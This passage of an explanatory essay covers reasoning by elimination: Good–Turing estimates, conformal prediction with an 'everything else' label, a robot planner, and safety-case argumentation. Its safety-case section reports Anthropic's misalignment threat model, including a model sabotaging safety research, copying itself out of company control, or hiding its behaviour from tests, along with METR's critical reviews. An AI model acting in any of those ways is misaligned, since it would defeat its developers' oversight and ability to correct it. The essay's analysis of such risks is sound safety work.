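1. Imagine N + 1 replies, drawn independently with the same probabilities each time.
2. The last reply is new if no earlier reply matches it, which means that it is the only one of its kind among the N + 1.
3. The order of independent replies carries no information, so the last one is as likely as any other to be the only one of its kind. The chance that it is new therefore equals the expected share of one-offs among the N + 1 replies.
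4. We have only N replies, so we use the share of one-offs among those instead.

Let p be the probability that a reply names a particular cause. That cause appears exactly once in N + 1 replies with probability (N + 1) × p × (1 − p)^N. Summing this over all causes and dividing by N + 1 gives the expected share of one-offs, Σ p(1 − p)^N. The chance that the last reply names a new cause is the same sum, because for each cause, the last reply must name it and the previous N must not. *Forking* (2026) states this identity and notes that the estimate fails after a single reply, when it is always 100%.

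Twenty replies is also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N replies is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N) of the truth. At 95% confidence and N = 20, that is more than 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. About 2,600 replies would reduce it to 10 points. The actual error will usually be much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the difference between 15% and 10% after 20 replies means little.

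The estimate also depends on what counts as the same reply. If one of the eight network replies said "packet loss at the provider" and the engineer counted it separately, there would be four one-offs and the estimate would rise to 20%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the method to language model output and treats its figures as upper limits because it groups outputs by wording, which leaves some paraphrases counted separately.

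A more basic limit is that Good–Turing estimates how likely the model is to give a new answer, not whether the list contains the true cause. If the cause is a certificate problem and the model never generates that answer, it could answer "network" 20 times in a row. The estimate would then be zero, even though the true cause is missing. A low estimate therefore means only that asking again is unlikely to add to the list. A high estimate is more informative, because it shows that the list lacks answers the model can generate and that asking again is likely to add some of them.

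### A label for "everything else"

To connect what a model says with what is true, we need questions whose answers we already know. Conformal prediction uses such questions to build sets of answers that contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, adapted it to language models by adding a label for "everything else", meaning every answer the model hasn't produced. In outline, the method has four steps:

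1. Sample several answers to each question and merge those that mean the same.
2. Score each answer as 1 minus its estimated probability. Score "everything else" as 2 minus the estimated chance that the right answer is still unseen, which comes from Good–Turing.
3. On the questions with known answers, record the score of the right answer. If the model never produced it, record the score of "everything else".
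4. Find the cut-off that covers 90% of the recorded scores. For a new question, include everything that scores no higher than the cut-off.

Sampled answers score below 1 and "everything else" scores at least 1, so the method adds "everything else" only when the sampled answers alone can't meet the target. Suppose a company tests this on its past outages. If the model failed to name the true cause in 5% of them, the method can reach a 90% target without adding "everything else". If the model failed in 30% of them, the cut-off will be above 1. The sets will then include every sampled cause, and also "everything else" whenever the model's replies varied enough.

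The 10% of errors that the target allows will then fall on outages in which the true cause was missing and the model's replies varied the least, so the engineer gets no warning when the model keeps repeating a few wrong causes. The 90% is also an average over many outages, not a guarantee for this one, and it holds only if new outages resemble the old ones. It could therefore fail to hold for an unfamiliar kind of failure, when the engineer needs it.

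Adding "everything else" has a cost, because a set that includes it excludes nothing. Noorani and colleagues count such a set as correct, so a system could reach 100% by adding the label every time and be no use to anyone. They therefore penalise it heavily and measure how often each method resorts to it. They compared their method with two others, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, which they had modified to use the same label. All three drew about the same number of answers per question:

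| Task | Target for correct sets | New method: sets with "everything else" | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing shapes from drawing code | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Maths word problems | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The new method came within about one percentage point of the target each time and gave far fewer empty warnings on two of the three tasks. The tests used two old and fairly weak models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, and every question had a single answer that a program could check. Questions about what caused an outage or a patient's symptoms rarely have such an answer, and a company's archive of past outages may contain wrong conclusions reached by elimination.

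### Adding hypotheses when the list fails

A system can also treat its list as provisional and extend it when it can't proceed. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HUME, a planner for household robots. A robot starts with a partial model of its surroundings, such as the rooms and objects it knows about and what its actions do. If someone asks for a heated chicken burger and the model contains no burger, an ordinary planner would be unable to produce a plan.

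HUME compares the request with the robot's model and prompts a language model to suggest what is missing. The language model might suggest that there is a burger in the second fridge, or that pressing a certain button adds heating time. Each suggestion starts as "unknown", usually with a condition for testing it. To check for the burger, the robot has to be next to the fridge with the door open. The planner then combines the tests with the task, so the robot looks in the fridge on the way to heating the burger. If there is no burger, the suggestion becomes "false", and a record of past results makes the language model less likely to propose it again.

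Xiao and colleagues report that this worked in simulations and with real robots. Keeping "unknown" separate from "false" prevents the robot from treating an unopened fridge as empty. But a language model that can interpret images judges the result of each test, and it may be wrong. A suggestion with no test condition also counts as true automatically.

The larger problem for elimination is deciding when to extend the list. The robot can detect that it is stuck because its model offers no way to reach the goal, but an engineer with one cause left doesn't feel stuck. An engineer who waits until every listed cause has failed will extend the list only after someone has tested the network properly, and perhaps after a wasted hour on the telephone. A better rule would be to extend the list whenever the last remaining cause has no direct support or explains the evidence badly, as the careless kitchen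 did with the five positive salmonella tests.

### Keeping a record of open doubts

Developers of aircraft, railways and other dangerous systems often have to write a safety case, a document arguing that the system is safe enough to use. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a way of writing one called eliminative argumentation. The developer lists reasons to doubt the claim and then tries to remove them with evidence. Suppose the claim is that a train's brakes will stop it in time. Doubts can be of three kinds:

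- **About the claim:** the brakes may fail on icy rails.
- **About the evidence:** the instruments in the brake test may have been faulty.
- **About the inference:** the brakes may have passed every test and still fail in conditions that nobody tested.

If the developer has removed three doubts out of four, the method records this as 3|4, which is not a probability of 75%. If a reviewer raises a fifth doubt, the record changes to 3|5, which is reasonable because the argument now has two open doubts instead of one. But the count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one, and a developer could improve it by splitting an easy doubt into several, so the list of open doubts is more useful than the count.

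An argument by elimination is always open to the third kind of doubt, that something outside the list was responsible. The engineer never considered this doubt, but a written record keeps it visible until someone gives a reason to close it.

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, argues that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means models acting on aims their developers did not intend. The argument covers eight ways this might happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. One of its numbered claims, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a completeness premise, and outsiders can challenge it because Anthropic wrote it down.

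According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's previous report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it now rates the risk from its models in February as low instead of very low, and it concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is sound reasoning, because finding a missing item is evidence that the method used to make the list may have missed others too.

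### "Ruled out" or just unlikely?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

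The disagreement is about what to infer from a missing record. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its tests and monitoring having found no severe misalignment. That is strong evidence only if they would probably have found it, just as the missing entry in the update log is strong evidence only if the log records nearly every release. Anthropic acknowledges the problem by listing, among its argument's limitations, that models may be better at hiding their behaviour than it believes.

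Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion mainly for another reason, that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This reason depends less heavily on the list of eight, because a model that lacks the necessary skills can't succeed by a ninth route either, unless that route is much easier. But it gets weaker as models become more capable, while good evidence that a model was not misaligned would not weaken in the same way.

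METR's review has its own limits. It was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument better than the underlying evidence. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

METR had access to much more private data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI systems that automate AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only the low risk rating would have missed this possibility, which matters most for the next model. In both reviews, METR accepted the overall verdict but not everything said to support it.

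### One answer, rewritten

The methods above suggest how to improve the kind of answer that an engineer might get from a chatbot today:

> The database is running and there has been no update, so the network must be down. Contact your provider.

A better version might read:

> The network is the most likely cause so far, but it has not been tested and there is no direct evidence for it. This answer compares three common causes of outages and does not draw on a list of the parts this site needs. The database is an unlikely cause because it responded to a test query, although the query may have reached the backup copy. A faulty update is very unlikely because every release has to pass through the log, which shows none since Thursday. The server's error messages and anything else the site depends on have not been checked. Before calling the provider, it would help to open the site in a browser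 and read the error. If the server sends any reply, the network is probably working and the cause may not be among these three.

The engineer can still act on the new answer. It lists the candidates and where they came from, gives the reason for each exclusion so that the engineer can spot a bad one, and states what would reopen the question. The browser test would expose the expired certificate even though the answer never mentions certificates, because browsers normally warn about an expired certificate and can do so only after the server has replied.

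No experiment has shown that this proposal would help engineers. The closest evidence concerns simpler expressions of doubt. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A long account of what the system checked could therefore make a weak conclusion more convincing, so there is good reason to put the main doubt in the first sentence.

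Naming a particular gap may also prompt people to fill it. Razniewski and colleagues decline to give a real example of an incomplete database entry, because readers of their earlier papers kept completing the entries mentioned there. That is only an anecdote, but an engineer can act on "the server's error messages have not been checked" more easily than on "there may be other causes". If every answer ends with the same general warning, people will probably learn to skip it. A general instruction to be careful is not enough for the system either, since models given the safety rule in the medical exam questions still chose invalid options about half the time.

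Extra checks and questions also take time, so they are not always worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, the probability of an unlisted cause was 25% after the engineer had cleared the database and the update. Suppose a needless call to the provider wastes an hour, while the browser test takes two minutes and would reveal half of the unlisted causes. The test then saves an average of 0.25 × 0.5 × 60 = 7.5 minutes, more than the two minutes it takes, so the engineer should do it first. If the probability of an unlisted cause were below about 7%, the test would take more time than it saved, and the engineer should call the provider right away.
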